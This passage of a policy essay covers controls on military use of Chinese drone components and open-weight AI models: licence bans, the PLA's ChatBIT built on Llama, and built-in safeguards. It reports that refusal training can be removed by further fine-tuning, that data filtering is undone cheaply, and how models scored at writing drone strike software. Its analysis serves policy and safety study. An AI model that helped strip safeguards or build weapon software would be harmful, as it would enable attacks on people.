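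The same ban covers power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity supply. The concern there is foreign equipment inside American homes, factories and power systems, rather than weapons made from it. Like the Pentagon's listing of Unitree, the ban restricts only American buyers, and a company that loses them may try harder to sell to armies or resellers elsewhere.

Lithuania's 2024 ban on Chinese drones and the Pentagon's "Blue List" of approved drones also protect the buyer, both against spying and against the kind of pressure Skydio faced when its batteries did not arrive. They may indirectly help export controls too, because if such rules create enough demand for factories outside China, Ukraine might one day be able to buy its motors elsewhere. For now, they increase competition for the few non-Chinese parts.

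### When treating both sides alike favours one of them

In March 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov asked DJI on Ukraine's behalf to "block your products that are helping Russia to kill the Ukrainians". A month later DJI stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine, a neutral stance Ukraine had not asked for. Ukrainians object that such a halt treats an invaded country and its invader as equally at fault. They also have a practical objection that does not depend on who is in the right.

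Halting sales to both sides does more harm to the army that relies more on the product. In the first weeks of the war that was probably Ukraine. Tollast cites a Ukrainian charity's account that Ukrainian forces used "thousands" of DJI Mavics in the fighting around Kyiv, while Russia had few reconnaissance drones and used them mainly to support air strikes and artillery. The Mavics let small groups of soldiers find and attack columns of tanks. Russia had far more artillery and aircraft, so losing access to camera drones would have weakened it less.

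Russia may also find it easier than Ukraine to get round export rules. It shares a long border with China and deals with a friendly government there, while Ukraine has to bring its parts through countries that China is watching. CSIS argues that China's stated wish to keep its drones out of the war "rings hollow" while it continues to supply Russia. Ukrainian manufacturers told the Associated Press that they fear Chinese factories will serve Russian customers first. An executive at a drone camera company said that if China stopped supplying Ukraine, "we are blinded".

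However, if Ukraine really bought 60 percent of DJI's Mavics in 2023, DJI's halt in sales did not leave it at a disadvantage for long, at least in numbers. Chinese parts have kept Ukraine's drones flying throughout the war. A person familiar with Beijing's thinking told Reuters that if Russia was turning civilian drones into weapons, so was Ukraine.

DJI may not have been free to choose a side. Didi, a Chinese taxi-hailing company, announced early in the war that it would leave Russia, then reversed its decision, apparently because Beijing demanded it. Suspending sales to both countries was probably the most a Chinese company could do against Russia. If DJI had kept selling to both, Ukraine and Russia could each have bought its Mavics more cheaply.

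The complaint is therefore stronger against China's controls than against DJI's halt. DJI stopped dealing with both armies, and both turned to the same dealers. Under a licensing system, officials decide whether to approve each buyer, so they can apply a neutrally worded rule unevenly without announcing it. The ministry does not publish which applications it refuses, so Ukraine will have to judge the November 2026 rules by whether it keeps finding new Chinese engines in the drones it shoots down.

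## Licence terms that forbid military use of downloadable models

Customs officers have at least one chance to stop a drone engine bound for a foreign army, because it has to cross a border, but nobody inspects the download of an AI model. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the licence is the developer's main remaining means of control over the people who run it, and some developers use it to forbid military use.

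The best-known ban is in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In 2024 researchers tied to the Chinese military described a chatbot they had built on Llama. Meta objected but could do little else. No developer is known to have enforced a military-use clause against someone who had downloaded its model's weights.

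### What it takes to enforce the terms

Meta lets people copy, run and modify Llama for free if they accept its licence, which includes the acceptable use policy. If an arms maker accepts the licence and then uses Llama in a targeting system, Meta could sue it for breach of contract. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it could also sue for infringement, because the arms maker had permission to copy them only on Meta's conditions.

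Licence terms that forbid military use can be binding even if nobody signs them. Most US courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2025).

But Meta would have to find out about the targeting system before it could sue. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model that someone else is running, so it has to rely on journalists, researchers and whatever users publish. Developers have also disclosed little about how they look for breaches. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed the policies of ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published their forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the bans.

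Meta would then have to identify the user, who may have got the weights from somebody else, and find a court with power over that user. Under the Llama 2 licence, disputes go to the courts of California. A Californian company would have to obey their orders, but a foreign army's institute could claim state immunity, and courts in its own country would be unlikely to enforce an American judgment against it.

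Even if Meta won in court, it might not gain much. It gives Llama away, so it would struggle to calculate its loss. A court could order the user to delete the model, but Meta would have no way to check whether the user had done so.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Unlike a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it, a copyright binds everyone. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms and then posts a copy of Llama online without those terms, and an arms maker downloads it. If copyright protects the weights, Meta can sue the arms maker for copying them without permission. If not, Meta may have a claim only against the student. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences.

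Some think US copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have had creative control over a work. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning a question into an answer.

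Ordinary software also reaches users as a string of numbers that people can't read, and courts protect it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights because its numbers are a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers whether high-level control of the training could make someone their author, but treats the functional nature of weights as the harder problem.

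A developer could instead claim copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can easily switch to other software. The developer could also argue that the weights contain stored copies of material it owns. Few developers would want to argue this in court, because authors and publishers suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books and articles.

In the United States, a contract claim can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to survive preemption better than bans on building competing models, because bans on harmful uses concern what people do with a model rather than the copying itself. A ban on military use would presumably be more likely to survive for the same reason.

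When they wrote, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. Many developers collected training data from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could hurt them. That is a more likely reason than cost, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Meanwhile, according to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, many organisations take a "calculated risk" and assume that copyright covers weights.

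### ChatBIT

Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published on 1 November, brought wide attention to the Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT. Six researchers had built it from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions. Some were from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the Chinese army (PLA), and others were from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

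The researchers fine-tuned Llama with about 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already paid to train Llama to handle language, using about a trillion tokens, and the researchers only had to adapt it to military subjects. Avoiding that expense is a large part of the appeal of a downloadable model.

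News reports made ChatBIT sound stronger than the evidence warrants. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it outperformed models about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, traces that figure to a claim about Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based chatbot that ChatBIT beat. The two tests Cheung names, BLEU and ROUGE, mainly measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one example, ChatBIT accurately described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

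This might help an analyst who reads foreign publications, but it is poor evidence that ChatBIT could help to command troops. Its makers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions later. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, they also warned that current language models produced made-up facts too often to be used directly in open-source intelligence.

The researchers did not disclose whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, and Pomfret and Pang could not confirm the model's capabilities. It is also unclear which licence applied. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 as the base model but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the original Llama. Cheung also links ChatBIT to the paper that introduced the original Llama. Meta released that model for non-commercial research, but unofficial copies soon spread online, so the team may never have accepted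 Meta's terms.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta did not announce a lawsuit. It learned of the breach and the names of those responsible only because they had published a paper, and it still had no realistic way to bring them to court or recover their copy of the model.

Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC also used Llama 2 in simulations of radar jamming, and others at an institute under the arms maker Norinco explored using it for simulated combat. A military project that published nothing could have used Llama without Meta finding out.

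### Meta lets the American military in

That same month Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and their national-security contractors. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* reports that Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* adds that Scale AI was adapting Llama for national-security work, and that Meta expected the model to help with logistics and tracking terrorists' money.

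Meta made the same exception in November 2024 for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added further allies in Europe and Asia, along with NATO and European Union institutions. It kept the ban for other users, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in 2025, still forbids military and warfare uses in the same words. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask for permission for uses the policy forbids, and promises to consider requests case by case. This resembles an export control, except that a company runs it and no customs officers enforce it. Meta can legally make such exceptions because a licensor may give one user permission and refuse another.

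Given these exceptions, the ban doesn't seem to be an objection to military use in general. It lets Meta choose which armed forces it works with and disown use by the rest. It may also help Meta avoid trouble under US arms-export rules, which the policy mentions by name. A company can consistently want its own country's army and its allies to have a tool while wanting to keep it from a rival army.

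But the clause is badly suited to that purpose. Contractors in the United States and allied countries, who would probably have obeyed it, now have permission for military use. Chinese military institutes ignored it and kept their copies. Elsewhere, it still restrains only the arms makers and armed forces that respect licences.

### Why open-source licences cannot forbid a use

Many open-weight models come with a standard open-source licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0. The MIT licence lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", as the text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* shows. The Apache licence grants copyright permission irrevocably, so a developer that regrets a release cannot withdraw permission from users who follow the licence's terms.

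A developer that added a ban on military use would no longer be offering the standard licence and could not properly call the result open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not accept licences that exclude a field of activity. One practical reason for this rule is that programmers combine code from hundreds of projects and could not keep track of a different list of forbidden uses for each.

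Permissive licences also suit models better than restrictive ones do. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that open-source licences fit models awkwardly because they were designed for code. A user who may do almost anything with a model has little reason to care whether its weights are under copyright, but a developer that wants to forbid certain uses may need that copyright to sue.

"Responsible AI" licences, known as RAIL, are meant to allow free use of a model except for a list of forbidden uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote a similar licence. Its stated aim, in the preamble reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, is "both the open and responsible downstream use" of the model. The licence forbids "military use in any way", among other uses, according to the text quoted by ConductAtlas.

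The licence is meant to pass these limits from one user to the next. Anyone who releases a modified version of the model may choose a different licence, but DeepSeek requires it to include at least the same restrictions. The licence also requires users who offer the model to others to make them comply. In theory, this would bind the arms maker who got a copy from a student. But if someone passes on the weights without the terms, the developer again needs a copyright to sue the next user.

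Developers often change their terms between versions, so each row of this table applies only to the release it names.

| Release | Licence | Rule on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Meta's own | Forbidden unless Meta gives permission |
| DeepSeek models under its own licence | RAIL-style | Forbidden "in any way" |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | MIT, plus a duty on very large businesses to display the model's name | None |
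| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | Moonshot's own, with limits on large cloud resellers | None reported |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | MIT | None |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | None specific; the policy requires users to obey the law |

DeepSeek's licence terms have confused even lawyers. Legaltech News (2025) placed R1 under the custom licence that bans military use, but DeepSeek's own page for the model lists the weights under the MIT licence. Developers can also license a model's code and weights separately, so a licence file beside the code may not cover the weights.

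Moonshot's licences show that a Chinese developer will restrict users when its own income or reputation is at stake. A clause in the K2 licence, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Interconnected reports that companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement to resell K3 as a cloud service. Neither rule covers an army that runs K3 on its own computers.

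### The Chinese army turns to DeepSeek and Qwen

ChatBIT's makers started from an American model, but by 2025 the Chinese army (PLA) was asking suppliers for Chinese ones. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts. Reuters' *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes a DeepSeek-powered Norinco military vehicle unveiled that February. Reuters also found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek, but only one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

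McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives examples from thousands of documents on AI-related procurement. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Other requests involved command of groups of uncrewed vehicles, propaganda, and a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips for research with two models, which it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.

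The laboratory probably meant a DeepSeek model that is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 retrained on R1's answers. If so, Meta's military ban still applied on paper. The tender suggests that nobody was worried about the ban, and someone who knew the model only by DeepSeek's name might not have known about it.

These documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has, because a request may go unfilled. McFaul and Bresnick accept that public tenders cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Jamestown Foundation notes that notices for military AI are few on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Recorded Future concludes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. It considers their use for intelligence work only likely, based on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied a model for that purpose, and warns that companies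 selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

Experts at a Chinese army artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous machines. They considered DeepSeek's V3 more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply than R1 and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

Even so, the tenders show that a licence would make little difference here. The MIT and Apache licences don't forbid military use, so the PLA doesn't breach them by using models released under those terms. DeepSeek's custom licence does forbid it, but to enforce that licence in court DeepSeek would have to sue its own country's army. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Even if that is wrong, a lawsuit is very unlikely.

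In the first section's formula, h (the chance that the control holds) is close to zero for Meta's clause against the PLA. By 2025, r (the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute) was probably close to 1, because Chinese military institutes could have turned to DeepSeek and Qwen even if Meta had been able to make them all delete Llama.

### The case for keeping the clauses

Companies with lawyers are the most likely to obey a military-use clause. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, calls licensing "the threshold issue" and tells companies to confirm that a licence permits their intended use before they deploy a model. A defence contractor that ignored a ban would risk a lawsuit in a country where it has assets, and might have to rebuild a product around another model. Meta's exception is evidence that the clause had some effect, since American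 contractors would have had little need for permission if they had been willing to ignore it.

Companies are not always careful about licences. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a feature built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file. The publicity about both omissions may make other companies more careful. But outsiders could examine these widely available products, which they cannot do with most military software.

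A clause against military use also gives a developer grounds to ask a public platform to remove a military version of its model, without first winning in court. Removal would make that version harder to find but would not affect existing copies. Meta tried something similar with the original Llama, sending copyright notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies, but gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

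The strongest argument for these clauses may be that they set a norm. ChatBIT's makers did not need Meta's approval, but the ban let Meta call their work unauthorised, which a developer who had released a model under an MIT licence could not have done. Meta's exception weakens the norm, because other governments can reasonably take it to mean that military use is acceptable for some armies. Cheung considers such clauses "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that global forums on AI have paid too little attention to military uses of open models.

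Lawmakers could give licence terms more force. California's AI Transparency Act does this for the labelling of AI-generated content. Developers must require licensees by contract to keep the labelling feature, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it. A similar law for military use would still depend on someone discovering the breach.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses directly rather than let companies decide what to forbid. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, and a public authority can enforce it even when the developer is unwilling to enforce its licence. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, has sued website operators over sexual images made with modified open models, although the models' developers had not sued. But a city attorney cannot sue a foreign army, and few governments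 would pass a law against arming their own forces with these models.

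## Safeguards built into downloadable models

A licence works only if users obey it or a court can enforce it against them. Some developers also build limits into the model, which apply to everyone who downloads it. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

People with access to a model's weights can fairly easily remove its refusals of harmful requests. Training a model without dangerous knowledge has held up much better in experiments on biology. But software that guides a drone to a target relies on ordinary engineering and computer vision, and a model without that knowledge would hardly be worth releasing.

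### Training a model to refuse

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns language, facts and skills by predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous collection of text. The developer then shapes its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples and graded answers. The model learns to refuse requests in this second stage, when the developer rewards it for declining to help with, say, a biological weapon.

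Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can train it a little more until it answers those requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that a company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, just by adapting the model to harmless data of its own.

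Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already altered. These models spread even more easily than the altered firmware for DJI's drones, because nobody has to visit a service centre to get them.

The chance that a control holds (h in the first section's formula) is therefore low for refusals in an open-weight model, even against people with little skill. Refusals still affect people who use the original version casually or through an app whose operator has left them in place.

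### OpenAI tests its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

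The altered model refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and could keep its general ability. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while a version trained for biology scored higher than the human experts.

However, the altered models did worse overall on capability tests than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered models did not reach that level. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

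OpenAI was evaluating a model it wanted to release. However, the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and tested competing open-weight models without it. This weakness in the study made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which works against the study's conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with more data or better tools might get further than they did.

The comparison with other open-weight models resembles the "foreign availability" test in US export law, which depends on whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but every developer can make it, and each new model then makes the next look less harmful. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

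The study also provides little evidence about conventional weapons. At the time, OpenAI's risk framework tracked biology and chemistry (as one category), cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and the researchers tested the first two categories.

### Leaving knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of training makes a safeguard harder to undo. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text, but for the others they first removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

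The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two entries from a list of specialist terms, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. This check took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

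The researchers then asked harmless questions closely related to what an attacker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

Next, the researchers simulated an attack by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text quickly undid one of the older safeguards, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing subject.

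Still, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable texts, which may be harder to get than the computing. The texts and tests that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their experiment had cost more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

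Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. This matters more as models become able to search the web, although a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. The models in the experiment were also small and much weaker than those that companies sell.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two studies don't contradict each other, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing nearly every document about it. But they suggest that a developer can filter its data with very little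 effect.

### Results from 2026

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins as a chatbot does in text. They left viral proteins out of the training data. The resulting models were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the effect was greater in larger models. But training the models on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost at most about $80. The attacker in this test already had the data that the filter had removed, and so did not face the main obstacle in *Deep Ignorance*.

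*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by training a model to be bad at one subject while it learned everything else. Medical knowledge served as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The result so far is for a small model, but if the method works on models hundreds of times larger, it could make an attack considerably more expensive.

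The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences currently available. That seems right, but as much because the other defences are weak as because filtering is strong. In biology, filtering may stop a person who lacks machine-learning skills or access to the right texts, but it would not stop a laboratory that has both.

### Why this does not carry over to drones

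Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it succeeds with facts about pathogens and fails with general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful skills are intertwined, as with hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as defending a computer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes dual-use information as hard to filter well. It suggests that the developer of a hosted model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one.

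The ability to write software for a small attack drone is especially hard to remove from a model without removing useful abilities too. The software has to find an object in a camera picture, track it and steer towards it. A drone that films a cyclist does nearly the same, and driver-assistance systems and warehouse robots do some of it. To remove the ability, a developer would have to leave out much of computer vision and control engineering, and probably a good deal of mathematics and programming, which would leave a model that few customers would want.

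None of these filtering experiments tried to remove such a skill, so this is an inference from how they worked. A developer could still leave narrower subjects, such as warhead design, out of the training data. That might hinder some weapons projects, but it wouldn't affect someone who already has a grenade and needs flight software. Refusals have a related weakness. They depend on the model recognising what the software is for, and a film crew may use nearly identical code.

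### Anthropic's drone simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of how well AI models write flight software for armed drones. It compared four of its own hosted models (Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5) with Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.

Each model received a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulation of a small camera drone, with wind and imperfect sensors. It wrote flight software, tested it, received the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight, and revised its code. It could do this 12 times per trial, or 15 in the payload task. Conditions changed slightly on every flight so that a model could not memorise one solution, and all the models faced the same set of changes.

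In the first task, the drone had to fly into a vehicle a few hundred metres away, which the simulation had marked in the first camera image. The researchers tested nine settings, varying the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings. In the second task, the drone had to drop three weights per flight on a target. A flight succeeded if the median miss was within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. In the third task, the drone had to follow a route while its satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. Each model had 12 practice flights, and the researchers then scored its software on five new ones.

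| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on a parked, easily seen vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| Strikes on a vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Strikes over all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Successful drops on a still, marked target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 92% | 83% |
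| Successful drops on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | under half | 53% |
| Successful drops on a camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | almost none | almost none |
| Successful drops on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |
| Typical distance from the destination after losing satellite navigation | 15–20 m | just under 30 m | just under 30 m | well over 100 m | well over 100 m |

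Kimi K3's results depend heavily on the task. It hit the parked, easily seen vehicle in about nine of 60 launches. Its hit rate over all 540 launches was 1.6 percent, which is also about nine hits, so it almost never hit the target in the other eight settings. K3 was much better at dropping a weight on a target. When the target moved slowly, it succeeded in more than half of its flights, while Sonnet 5 mostly missed.

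When satellite signals were accurate, K3 also flew its route competently, which Sonnet 5 could not do reliably in the wind. When the signals failed or became false, K3's software kept relying on them, and its drone ended up more than 100 metres from the destination. When the signal disappeared, about a third of Opus 5's flights ended within five metres of the destination. When the false position drifted slowly, every model did poorly, and none succeeded on the hardest route. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or evading the drone.

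Anthropic also tested the work that comes before an attack, such as finding out where a person is. The open-weight models came closer to Claude on these tasks. When estimating where people lived from a week of their posts, K3 had a median error of 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for the best Claude model. The gap was larger with photographs, at 385 kilometres compared with 37. Developers would find these skills just as hard to filter out, because they come from general knowledge of places and language.

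### What the scores can tell us

Anthropic ran its tests in simulation and accepts that nothing replaces testing on real hardware. The simulated images were far simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier. Other parts may have been harder than in reality, because camouflage may have hidden vehicles more effectively and some real drones carry better cameras or a dedicated target-tracking unit. The tests also did not measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

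Anthropic describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models had no internet access, no finished software to build on and no engineer correcting their mistakes. This is a good reason not to dismiss K3's low scores, since a user might recognise an error that the model repeated in every trial. But the same help would be available to someone using no AI model, so the possibility of such help doesn't show how much K3 adds.

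K3 may add little to an army's capabilities. Anthropic notes that on some Ukrainian attack drones, the pilot already selects the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. An army that can obtain such equipment does not need a chatbot to write worse software. A small group without engineers has more to gain, though it still needs drones, explosives and somewhere to test them.

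Anthropic sells access to hosted models and competes with companies that give their models' weights away, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that open-weight models are dangerous and that safeguards on a company's own servers are necessary. It also chose the tasks, ran the tests and called the open-weight models' ability "concerning". That description fits K3's score on payload drops better than its 1.6 percent strike rate.

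The numbers reflect less well on Anthropic than that conclusion does. Its models wrote the best attack software, and the weapons projects it has reported from China, Russia and Yemen used Claude. In September 2026, someone who wanted the most capable assistant for this work would have preferred a closed model, if its owner failed to stop them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

That preference may not last. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came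 out a month earlier.

These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the true gap may be longer. The gap is also not clearly closing. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in 2026.

In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and closed models is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases that estimate on the scores of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June. K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November, about five months later.

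If drone software followed the same pattern, an open-weight model would match the best of Anthropic's September scores by about spring 2027. It could take longer, because closed models may be further ahead in this kind of engineering than they are on a general index. Kimi K3 was only three months behind on the general index at its release, but it scored near the weakest Claude model in two of the three drone tasks. Anthropic's published drone scores do not include K3.1 Pro.

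The few months' lead that closed models have over open-weight models gives defenders some time to prepare for capabilities that anyone will soon be able to download. But engineers in a long weapons programme can wait until an open-weight model is good enough for their purpose, and further progress in closed models then makes no difference to them.

### Models that fly with the drone

In Anthropic's tests, the models wrote software before the flight, and the drone then flew without them. An engineer can write such software in an office with a good internet connection, using a hosted model if its provider allows it. An army might also want a general-purpose model to make decisions during the flight, which depends much more on having the model's weights.

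Electronic jamming is the main reason to run an AI model on the drone itself. A drone that uses a model in a distant data centre needs a radio link, which the enemy tries to cut in a war. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that an onboard model avoids this weakness but has to be small. A more capable model needs more memory and a heavier, more expensive chip that uses more power, and it may respond too slowly for fast flying.

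Moonshot, which publishes its models under the Kimi brand, says K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class. That is more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and far too large for a small drone. GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Even then, they would have to prove fast and reliable enough for combat. GovAI finds that no general-purpose AI system yet matches a human drone pilot. It expects armies to start by putting capable models on a few large, expensive aircraft, or by running them remotely and accepting the risk of jamming. Cheap drones would carry simpler models.

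Smaller open-weight models matter more than the best ones, which will not run on small quadcopters soon, because developers can shrink and adapt the smaller models and armies can train them on their own data. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request or close an account, but it can do neither when the model runs on a drone with no connection. The developer's only safeguards would be those built into the weights, which the army could remove before take-off.

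American companies could supply the US military with compact models, but GovAI says they give little priority to models that run outside data centres and may fear that an enemy would capture the weights. As a result, the best models an army can freely adapt are Chinese. GovAI worries that the US military will have to choose between these and weaker American ones. It recommends that American companies consider making compact models for military use, while acknowledging valid concerns that this could speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

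### The case for releasing weights

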